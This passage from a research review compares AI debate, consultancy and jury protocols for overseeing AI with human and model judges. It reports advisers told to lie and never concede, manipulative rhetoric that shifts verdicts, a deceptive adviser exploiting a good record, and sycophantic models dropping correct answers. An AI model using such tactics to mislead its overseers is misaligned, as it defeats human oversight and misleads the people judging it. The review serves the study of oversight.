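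If an adviser can predict the judge and chooses whichever answer the judge is more likely to accept, it will be right on the 80 ordinary questions and wrong on the 20 with the misconception. The judge's accuracy rises to 76%, because most of the adviser's answers are right. But the judge now accepts 80% of the wrong answers, compared with 48% in the assigned test. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would conclude that giving the adviser a choice had improved oversight. Relying on the assigned test would lead them to greatly underestimate how often the judge accepts this adviser's wrong answers.

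## Judges who begin with a false belief

Many debate experiments avoid misconceptions by using questions judges have no opinion about. Most judges in the human QuALITY debates started close to 50%. Even so, Michael and colleagues found that the dishonest side had appealed to a judge's mistaken intuition in 29% of wrong verdicts after debates and 24% after consultancies.

Overseers of real systems will often already have an opinion. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists prior beliefs among the sources of systematic error in human judgements of AI. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, counts biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision. When the judge starts out mistaken, arguing for the right answer means changing the judge's mind, whereas an advocate for the wrong answer only has to confirm what the judge believes.

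### COVID-19 claims

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They gave a verdict on each claim before and after three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants, and could cite sources and answer the participants' questions. The consultant argued for a randomly chosen side.

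Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell slightly from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Mainstream judges and sceptics each gained about seven points from debate. In the paper's headline comparison, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy among mainstream judges and 4.7 points higher among sceptics, though the difference among sceptics was not significant. Debate's advantage was larger among mainstream judges mainly because they became less accurate after consultancy, while sceptics became more accurate.

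The table shows how often judges agreed with the consultant's answer before and after the conversation, calculated from the reported results.

| Judges | Consultant's answer | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Right | 63% | 86% |
| Mainstream | Wrong | 36% | 71% |
| Sceptical | Right | 61% | 82% |
| Sceptical | Wrong | 42% | 53% |

Mainstream judges moved further toward wrong answers than toward right ones, so their truth-tracking fell from 27 points to 15. Among sceptics, it rose from 19 points to 29. Perhaps people who distrust official accounts of the pandemic also distrusted the consultant, while people who trust science were more impressed by its citations. Rahman and colleagues did not test this explanation. With only 34 people in each group, a few unusually credulous participants could have affected the results.

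A sceptical view of the pandemic was also a poor guide to who would be wrong about a particular claim. Before the debates, sceptics were right 62.0% of the time and mainstream judges 64.2%. The results for judges whose first verdict was wrong are a better test of false beliefs. Debate corrected 61.5% of wrong verdicts held with low confidence, 50.0% of those held with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those held with strong confidence. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the wrong verdicts held with strong confidence, which was not significantly different from debate.

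Judges were overconfident after both protocols, but less so after debate. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the judges did after consultancy.

### Unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues studied weaker beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements for each. Participants first chose between two general beliefs, for instance that engineers had or had not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, read a debate or took part in a consultancy about them, and chose again.

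In one pair of statements, the true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then concluded such flights were not viable. Anyone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked is likely to prefer the false statement.

Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant, with three turns of up to 100 words. Its instructions were to never concede and to argue from the general belief that matched its statement. In the supersonic debate, one debater cited Concorde's passenger service, while the other argued that a government cannot ban something that "doesn't functionally exist". The debaters did not know what the judge believed and had no hidden text to quote. Their instructions also called for persuasive rhetoric. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised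 by Cognitive Biases* (2026) separately examined the effect of such rhetoric on human judges.

The experiment had 507 human judges in five conditions, and each judged only one debate or consultancy. Among the 92 who read a debate and answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant gain (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who had a consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Confidence nevertheless rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale) than after debate (from 58 to 68).

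The two groups happened to start ten points apart, and chance could easily explain the difference between their final accuracies. Looking at who changed their mind gives stronger evidence for debate. The table gives these changes for both experiments, calculated from the reported percentages.

| Experiment and protocol | Began right, ended wrong | Began wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
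| COVID-19, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Unfamiliar science, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Unfamiliar science, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

In both experiments, consultancy and debate corrected about the same share of mistaken judges. Debate did better overall because fewer judges who started out right switched to a wrong answer. A consultant on the wrong side can mislead such a judge unopposed, whereas in a debate someone always defends the right answer. Corrections in consultancy depended heavily on which side the coin flip gave the consultant. In the COVID-19 experiment, 75% of mistaken judges ended up right when the consultant argued for the right answer, compared with 19% when it argued for the wrong one.

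People with the false general belief went from 20.0% accuracy to 44.4% after debate, which is still worse than chance (50%), and people with the true one went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant by itself. Debate corrected a similar share of the wrong answers in each group (13 of 36 and 6 of 18), so the false belief mostly affected people's accuracy before the debate.

After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different subtopic to see whether a correction would carry over. Participants were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The researchers suggest that the benefit did carry over, since accuracy was almost the same as on the original question. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points lower to 15 points higher, so accuracy could also have dropped substantially.

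### Checking an answer after seeing it

An adviser that chooses its own answers is usually right, so people have good reason to believe it, and its errors can be harder to notice. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom.

Each participant worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They gave an initial probability for each answer, read an answer and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

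Final accuracy was 73% with this guidance and 74% without it, not a significant difference. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from GPT-4. On average, they became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many reasoned that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

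Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. But the experiment does not isolate confirmation bias. Someone who searches for contrary evidence and finds none should become somewhat more confident, and the searches were hard. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Every participant also saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so there is no comparison group that did the same research without seeing it.

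The researchers also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a model outperformed both the model alone and unaided people. On factual questions, people who answered correctly exchanged fewer messages with the model, and those who sent none were the most accurate. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This can raise accuracy without anyone detecting the model's errors, and it stops working as oversight once the model is more knowledgeable than the person on every topic.

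They recommend open consultancy as a baseline for this reason. They knew of no published experiment in which an oversight protocol had beaten it with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser. Neither the COVID-19 experiment nor the one on unfamiliar science fills this gap, because the consultants in those experiments did not choose which answer to argue for.

### Beliefs written into a model's instructions

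Language models already knew most of the answers in Carro's question set, so debate had few false beliefs to correct. The researchers therefore tested the model judges with no added belief and with instructions to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table shows accuracy before and after debate, except in the last row, which shows accuracy before and after consultancy.

| Judge | No belief given | True belief given | False belief given |
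|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (consultancy) | 84.4% → 76.6% | 92.0% → 75.0% | 11.0% → 21.0% |

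Among judges without an added belief, only GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after both debate and consultancy, but only the drop after consultancy was significant. Three small open models also lost accuracy after debate, and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant.

When judges were given a belief before the debate, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved toward the truth whichever belief they started with, while GPT-5.2 moved further toward the belief it was given. Claude Sonnet 4 shifted in the same way as GPT-5.2, but the shifts were small enough to be due to chance. The shifts were larger, and significant before correction for multiple comparisons, when the final question concerned a different subtopic. In seven further sets of runs, panels of judges also moved further toward the beliefs they were given after the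 debate, although only 4 of the 14 changes remained significant after correction.

Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4, moving it significantly against its starting belief in both groups. The consultant defended the true and the false statement equally often, so a judge that always deferred to it would have ended at 50% accuracy from either starting point. Partial deference would produce the movement toward 50% seen in both groups, so this result does not show that consultancy is better at correcting false beliefs. Claude's accuracy over the two groups combined fell slightly, from 51.5% to 48.0%.

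These results are hard to interpret because the judges may have been playing a role. Carro and colleagues instructed them to respond "authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions". Before the verdict, the researchers also told the judges to ignore their general knowledge, but allowed them to change their view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that a model might find these instructions contradictory.

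A judge that keeps its false belief after a debate may have misunderstood the arguments, or it may have obeyed its instructions. In the second case, the judge is itself a stubborn agent holding a position the experimenter assigned, and its verdicts are weak evidence of how debate affects a judge who is sincerely mistaken. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time without an assigned belief, so with a false one it was probably suppressing answers it knew, whereas the human judges did not know the answers.

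Role-playing could also explain why Claude reacted differently to the two protocols. In a debate, one side always argues for the judge's assigned belief, so the judge can stay in character by agreeing with that side. In half of the consultancies, the only argument is against that belief, so the judge has to reject it to stay in character. The experiment did not test this explanation.

Rahman and colleagues got better results when they gave model judges the demographic profile and COVID-19 views of particular kinds of people. After debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for models without a persona and 70.1% for people. Rahman's team also tested model judges on climate claims, but tested people only on COVID-19 claims. Carro and colleagues suggest that their own instructions may have overridden more of what the models knew than Rahman's did.

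They tried to get around the problem in the small open models by changing the models' internal activity directly. They compared a model's activity when it answered as, say, an astronomer or someone afraid of flying with its activity when it answered normally, then kept it within the range typical of that persona. Used alone, this method barely instilled the false beliefs in two of the three models, and debate did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a model with a firmly held false belief would respond.

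The small models were also sensitive to the order of the arguments. Without any added belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. If the researchers had shown each debate in only one order, they could have concluded that debate greatly helps or greatly harms these judges.

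### Several judges

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of people who had read the same debate, forming 72 groups of three after the fact. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028), but they probably come mostly from the debate rather than from combining verdicts, and some of these people's verdicts had already been counted in the single-judge result.

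Voting amplifies the judges' tendency to be right or wrong. If three judges err independently, their majority is right 65% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 35% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Voting therefore helps once a debate has brought most judges above 50%. In groups where most members held the false general belief, the majority was right 19.4% of the time before the debate and still only 41.7% afterwards.

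Group discussion made judges more confident but no more accurate. In another condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading the debate (not significant after correction). After the discussion, their accuracy was 62.2%, and their average confidence had risen from 66 to 71.

Another 105 people each deliberated with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers assigned one model to each statement and did not tell participants who or what they were talking to. Participants' accuracy was 50.5% initially, 54.3% after the debate and 57.1% after the deliberation, and none of these changes was significant. Because the models were committed to opposite sides, the deliberation amounted to a second debate, so it is unsurprising that it added little to the first.

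The researchers also built panels of three or seven model judges. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and others mixed five models with different demographic personas. In every panel, a narrow majority received either the true or the false belief. After reading the debate, the judges exchanged arguments and gave a final verdict.

In panels of three Claude copies, judges who held the minority view after the debate changed their answer in 25.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Both differences were highly significant. Models also conform when they debate among themselves without a separate judge, which a later section covers.

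It is less clear whether judges with the true belief were more likely to give in. The table shows how often minority judges switched during the discussion.

| Panel | Minority judges with the true belief | Minority judges with the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

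In the uniform panels, judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, and the researchers suggest that wrong positions may have been more persuasive. This difference was not significant in the panels of three, even after allowing for the judges' confidence. In the mixed panels, judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. The contrast between mixed and uniform panels was significant for panels of seven but not for panels of three.

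Discussion significantly raised accuracy in the mixed panels of seven, from 58.3% to 64.3%, and slightly lowered it in the uniform ones. Members of the mixed panels differed in both model and persona, so either kind of diversity may explain the gain. But they also held the false belief less firmly and were more accurate even before the debate, which may have made the mistaken judges among them easier to correct.

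Requiring three-judge uniform panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, a significant drop. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, since the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong.

### The case for juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) made a theoretical argument for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury may reduce this risk. The AISI post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that AISI's own safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda both treat systematic human error as a weak point.

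The danger is greatest in debates that narrow to a single claim, like those Barnes and colleagues ran on physics puzzles. A dishonest debater who can steer the argument toward a claim the judge will get wrong may win even if the judge is right about nearly everything else.

Suppose each judge has a 20% chance of misjudging a claim. If their errors are independent, a majority of three will be wrong on about 10% of claims and a majority of seven on about 3%. If all the judges have the same misconceptions, the jury will be wrong on 20% of claims however large it is.

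Carro's uniform panels came close to this second case. When most of the copies had received the false belief, a majority vote of three copies was right 12.1% of the time both before and after the debate. With seven copies, it was right 16.7% of the time before and 20.7% after. Across all protocols, larger panels were not significantly more accurate than smaller ones after the debate or discussion.

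Even independent judges offer limited protection against a debater who can choose which claims to dispute. Out of 100 claims, the jury of seven in the example would still get about three wrong, and a dishonest debater might need only one of them. Voudouris and colleagues consider this worst case crucial. Carro's experiment could not test it, because the debaters had to defend the statements they were given and could not look for ones that a whole jury would misjudge.

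## How rhetoric and track record sway human judges

A judge who starts with no false belief can still be misled by a debater's presentation or an adviser's reputation. Two experiments from late 2026 varied these influences independently of the truth. In one, people judged debates about detective stories, with one side arguing in a manipulative style. In the other, people received advice from an adviser that had been right about all, half or none of the earlier questions.

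### The same rhetoric on both sides

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), researchers at Brown University used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had found most suspicious. Each side described the facts that helped its case, made its accusation and then rebutted the other side's. The judges read the debate but not the story.

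The researchers generated one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones for each story. In the manipulated debates, one side kept returning to its opening point, made longer arguments, used technical-sounding language or relied on faulty reasoning. They gave each style to the culprit's accuser as often as to the innocent suspect's accuser. Each of the 369 judges read a single debate and earned an extra 50 cents for choosing the right side.

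For the analysis, the researchers called the first speaker side A and the second side B. They defined a signed predictor, *X*, which was +1 if side A used the manipulative style, −1 if side B used it and 0 if neither did. If *P* is the probability that a judge chooses side A, their model is

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *α* + *β*·*X*.

Here *α* captures any general preference for side A, and *β* measures the effect of the rhetoric. Counterbalancing separates this effect from judges' accuracy. Side A accused the culprit in two of the stories and the innocent suspect in the other two, and each style appeared equally often on both sides of every story. Someone who judged all the manipulated debates would therefore choose the manipulated side half the time if they always found the culprit or always believed the first speaker. Only a response to the rhetoric itself would change that share.

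In the experiment, judges chose the side that used the rhetoric 58.6% of the time, 8.6 percentage points above 50% (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The model gives the same figure. Side A's estimated chance of winning was 69.3% when A used the rhetoric and 52.0% when B did, and half of that gap is 8.6 points.

Accuracy was about 51%, and truth-tracking only about 3 points, in both the manipulated and the plain debates. The rhetoric changed who won but not how often the truth won, because it helped the wrong side about as much as the right one. Assuming equal numbers of judges saw each arrangement, they were right roughly 60% of the time when the culprit's accuser used the rhetoric and 43% when the innocent suspect's accuser did. A dishonest debater would gain more if its honest opponent avoided such methods.

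Side A won 70.8% of the verdicts in the plain debates, 66.9% when A used the rhetoric and 49.7% when B used it. The rhetoric apparently raised side B's share of the verdicts by 21 points but didn't raise side A's. The 8.6 points are therefore an average over two sides that may not have benefited equally. Only 72 people judged a plain debate, however, so chance may explain much of the difference between the sides.

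### Why no single style stood out

The estimated shift was 11.1 points for longer arguments, 9.2 for returning to the opening point, 7.2 for technical language and 7.1 for faulty reasoning. None of these was statistically significant. Between 72 and 76 people judged debates with each style, about a quarter of the number in the combined analysis, so the standard errors were about twice as large. An effect of 8.6 points is about three standard errors in the combined analysis but only one and a half for a single style. The data are therefore consistent with all four styles working equally well, and also with one or two having no effect.

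The longer arguments may not be a fair test of rhetoric, because the researchers lengthened them by adding another relevant reason and the facts supporting it. A judge who found the longer version more convincing may have been responding sensibly to a fuller case.

The researchers also screened the debates before showing them to people. Six language models judged each manipulated debate and its plain version. The researchers kept a debate only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new one. The 8.6 points are therefore a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary rhetoric, which would probably be smaller. The screening makes the result more relevant to debaters that optimise against a judge, because they would also learn to repeat whatever had worked on that judge.

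A more serious limitation for debate is that the opponent could not respond to the rhetoric. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so any difference in verdicts came from the rewritten side. As a result, nobody could point out that a technical term added nothing or that an inference was faulty. Debate relies on the opponent to do this, so the experiment may overstate how well such rhetoric would work against an alert opponent.

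Four stories are also a small sample. The confidence interval accounts for variation among judges but is little help in predicting whether the result would hold for other stories. The same problem affects another of the paper's findings, that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier to judge.

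### Whether judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias, which the researchers defined as features of style or reasoning that might influence a judge. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% reported some bias, as did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

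Recognising the rhetoric may have helped judges resist it. But they were asked about bias only after giving their verdict, so they may instead have been more inclined to call a side biased once they had rejected it. The judges who identified the manipulated side were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). Discounting a manipulative speaker doesn't help when that speaker is right, as was true in half of these debates.

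Judges who based their explanation mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Telling judges to look for such evidence might therefore help, but the researchers did not test that instruction. The reasons judges gave also varied from story to story, so part of the difference may come from the stories.

### An adviser with a record

In November 2026, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied advisers who faced no opponent. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong. One concerns a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. Participants had to say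 whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9. (It was day 9.)

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. When the adviser was a language model, it was told to argue for an assigned answer, lie if that helped and never change sides. It defended the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Whatever its record, it agreed with the participant in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Participants in the feedback conditions learned the correct answer after each conversation.

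| Experiment | Judges | Adviser | Earlier advice right | Feedback | Judge's original answer to the final question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | GPT-4.5 | 100%, 50% or 0% | Yes | Unsure, right half the time |
| 2 | 128 students | GPT-4.5 | 100%, 50% or 0% | No | Unsure, right half the time |
| 3 | 420 students | GPT-4.5 in conversation, or a one-line hint | 100% or 0% | Yes or no, at random | Confident and right |
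| 4 | 263 adults recruited online | GPT-5 or another participant | 100% or 50% | Yes | Confident, right half the time |

The next table shows how often judges gave up their answer to the final question and adopted the adviser's.

| Experiment and adviser | Always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: model, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: model, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
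| 3: model, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: model, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: model, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: person, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

People who received feedback relied less on an adviser that had been wrong, but the adviser's record made no detectable difference to people who received none. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily have been due to chance, and in the second experiment, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The first two experiments took place at different times, so differences between their participants might have explained the contrast in their results. The third removed this possibility by assigning feedback at random.

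The third experiment's final question was always one that the judge had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Feedback made people less likely to believe an adviser that had always been wrong (21% instead of 48%), but more likely to believe one that had always been right and was now lying (67% instead of 38%). The 67% is therefore a false positive rate, not a measure of sensible trust. An adviser that saved its deception for one important question would benefit from having its earlier answers checked.

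Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high and is lost rather than gained. This fits the first two experiments, where people were unsure of their answers and the model persuaded nearly everyone unless feedback had exposed its errors. It fits the third less well, because people accepted a reliable adviser's advice much more often when they received feedback about it than when they received none. In the fourth, the model's success rose from 74% in the first conversation to 90% after a perfect record, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. Trust probably can grow when people begin with a firm opinion of their own, since that leaves it room to rise.

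Even with feedback, people underreacted to a bad record. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability 2.5 out of 7 but still adopted its answer 61% of the time. Some might have changed their minds anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's initial confidence, so someone with no confidence would switch half the time and someone who was certain would never switch. On the final questions, this estimate was about 40%, significantly lower than 61%. In the third experiment, the estimate was about 3%, and people adopted the always-wrong adviser's answer 21% of the time. The difference was not significant, but only about 50 people had that kind of conversation, so the result is weak evidence that the adviser no longer swayed people.

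The one-line hints gave an answer without any argument, but with feedback they were also more persuasive after a perfect record than after a bad one. People may have just used the adviser's record to judge whether its next answer would be right, without developing any rapport with it. Conversation was more persuasive than hints overall (42% against 17%), so the arguments had an effect of their own.

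Jones's participants received no reward for accuracy, which may have made them more willing to defer. Liu and colleagues did reward accuracy in their quiz experiment, and Claude's influence declined over repeated interactions while human persuaders' influence did not. But the quiz takers had not necessarily disagreed with Claude at the start, so any difference from Jones's results cannot be attributed to the reward alone.

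### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, some advisers were other participants who had answered the same questions and were then assigned a side. Across all conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with the judge from the start, judges ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A perfect record made the model much more persuasive on the final question than a mixed one did. For human advisers, the difference was small and not significant.

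The human advisers may have been unable to benefit from a good record because they explained even right answers badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended the right answer, compared with 5% for the model. One supported a correct answer by saying that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the model's. Participants did not know in advance whether their adviser was a person, but 94% of those who had talked to the model correctly guessed that it was an AI. Their beliefs about machines could therefore also have mattered, for instance if people expect past performance to predict future performance better for a machine than for a person.

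Human advisers were about as persuasive when arguing against their own original answer (48%) as when arguing for it (50%), but the results differed depending on whether the answer they defended was right. Advisers defending a wrong answer succeeded 43% of the time if they had originally chosen it and 26% if they had originally chosen the right one. Advisers defending the right answer succeeded 56% of the time if they had originally chosen it and 74% if they had originally got the question wrong. Arguing insincerely therefore seems to have made advisers less persuasive only when they were defending a wrong answer, although the groups were small.

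Despite its instructions, the model conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it defended a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended a right one. Nearly half of its concessions were on the sourdough question, where it conceded 54% of the time when arguing for day 5. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, never conceded.

Jones and colleagues also had a model label the tactics in each conversation. Advisers who used flattery in their first message tended to be more successful, even after controlling for how the judge opened the conversation. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so this is weaker evidence about rhetoric than the detective experiment.

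### When the truth had an advantage

Jones and colleagues tested whether the truth was easier to defend by combining 677 conversations from the four experiments in which the model disagreed with the judge. They used only first and final conversations in which the model's track record could not reveal whether it was now right. The model succeeded 81% of the time with right answers and 71% with wrong ones. The researchers estimated that this difference depended heavily on how confident the judge had been.

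| Judge's initial confidence | Accept right answer (*a*) | Accept wrong answer (*b*) | Truth-tracking (*a* − *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Most of the advantage came from confident, correct people becoming harder to mislead. People who were confident but wrong remained almost as easy to correct as those who were unsure. A likely reason is that people who are confidently right often know why, and can use that knowledge to find the fault in a bad argument, while unsure people have less to check it against.

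Confidence is a weak safeguard, however. Participants gave only 21% of their original answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. People also tend to consult an adviser about things they are unsure of, and the truth had almost no advantage when participants were unsure.

Some of the measured advantage may come from the adviser's concessions. When the model defended a falsehood, it had to argue against the answer it would normally give, and it sometimes conceded. Without the 12 conversations where it conceded, the overall advantage was just short of significance (p = 0.053), but the link with confidence was stronger. The model may have conceded because the judges argued well, in which case excluding those conversations understates the advantage.

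A larger study found much the same among people who were unsure. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. A fact-checking model rated about nine in ten of the theories false. In the first of four experiments, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The sizes of these shifts did not differ significantly, but arguments against the theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.

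The truth gained a clear advantage when Costello and colleagues told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Arguments for the theories then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguments against them still lowered it by 11.0. In the QuALITY debates, quotation-checking software restricted liars in a similar way. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a 2024 review of research on persuasion by language models, had already warned that the set-up of such experiments favoured the truth.

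### The missing opponent

These results are compatible with the premise of debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The advisers in Jones's experiments had no opponent, so the judge had to refute them alone. Judges who were unsure mostly failed, and those who were confidently right did better. An opponent could supply the objection that an unsure judge cannot think of.

Costello and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of a reply. In their first experiment, after the model had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. A debate judge isn't told which side was lying, so a reply would probably have less effect in a debate.

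Jones and colleagues suggest testing debate on factual questions like theirs. Carro and colleagues ran similar debates on unfamiliar science, and these made human judges more accurate. The detective debates also had two sides, but their judges did little better than chance. Those judges faced an especially tempting wrong answer, and neither debater could respond to the other's wording. An opponent may therefore help an unsure judge only if it can answer the argument the judge has just heard.

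## Language-model judges challenged by a one-sided persuader

When a user disputes a language model's answer, the model faces a persuader whom no one opposes. Early experiments on sycophancy tested this situation. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had a simulated user tell five chat assistants that their answers seemed wrong. The assistants often replaced correct answers with incorrect ones, even when they had said they were confident. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

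The researchers traced part of this behaviour to human feedback. In 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared, agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. People also tended to prefer truthful responses, so training on such comparisons rewards both truth and agreement.

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy models lose when a user challenges their answers. In 67,640 short conversations, ten models answered classification questions, and a simulated user then questioned each answer without offering evidence. The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points.

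All ten models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, but they still lost accuracy because most of their first answers were right. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Its first answers were right about 88% of the time, so it lost about nine right answers per 100 questions and could gain at most three or four. The user challenged every answer, so a challenge was no evidence of a mistake, and a model could benefit only by checking its answer again.

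### Newer models

The best current models rarely give in to this kind of pressure, but others still often do. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), three models each corrected 11 wrong answers after being flatly contradicted. But Gemini 3 Pro also abandoned 14 right answers, GPT-5.2 abandoned 30 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93. Claude's total number of right answers fell from 131 to 49.

In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on 200 engineering problems about trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars. Each model attempted the problems, then saw a correct solution from a simulated student who insisted that it was wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution for 1.6% of the problems it had solved itself, while GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did so for 50.0%. Over all 200 problems, OpenAI's GPT-6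 Astra confirmed 96.5% of the correct solutions and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 confirmed 92.5%.

A model's skill at the task only partly predicted its resistance to pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78.0% of the correct solutions under pressure. Some of those rejections may have had nothing to do with pressure, because Apostolakis and colleagues did not test neutral questions about correct work. They did test neutral questions about flawed work, and every model found at least 90% of the errors, so the resistant models were not just approving everything. The experiment tested pressure in only one direction, because no student insisted that flawed work was right.

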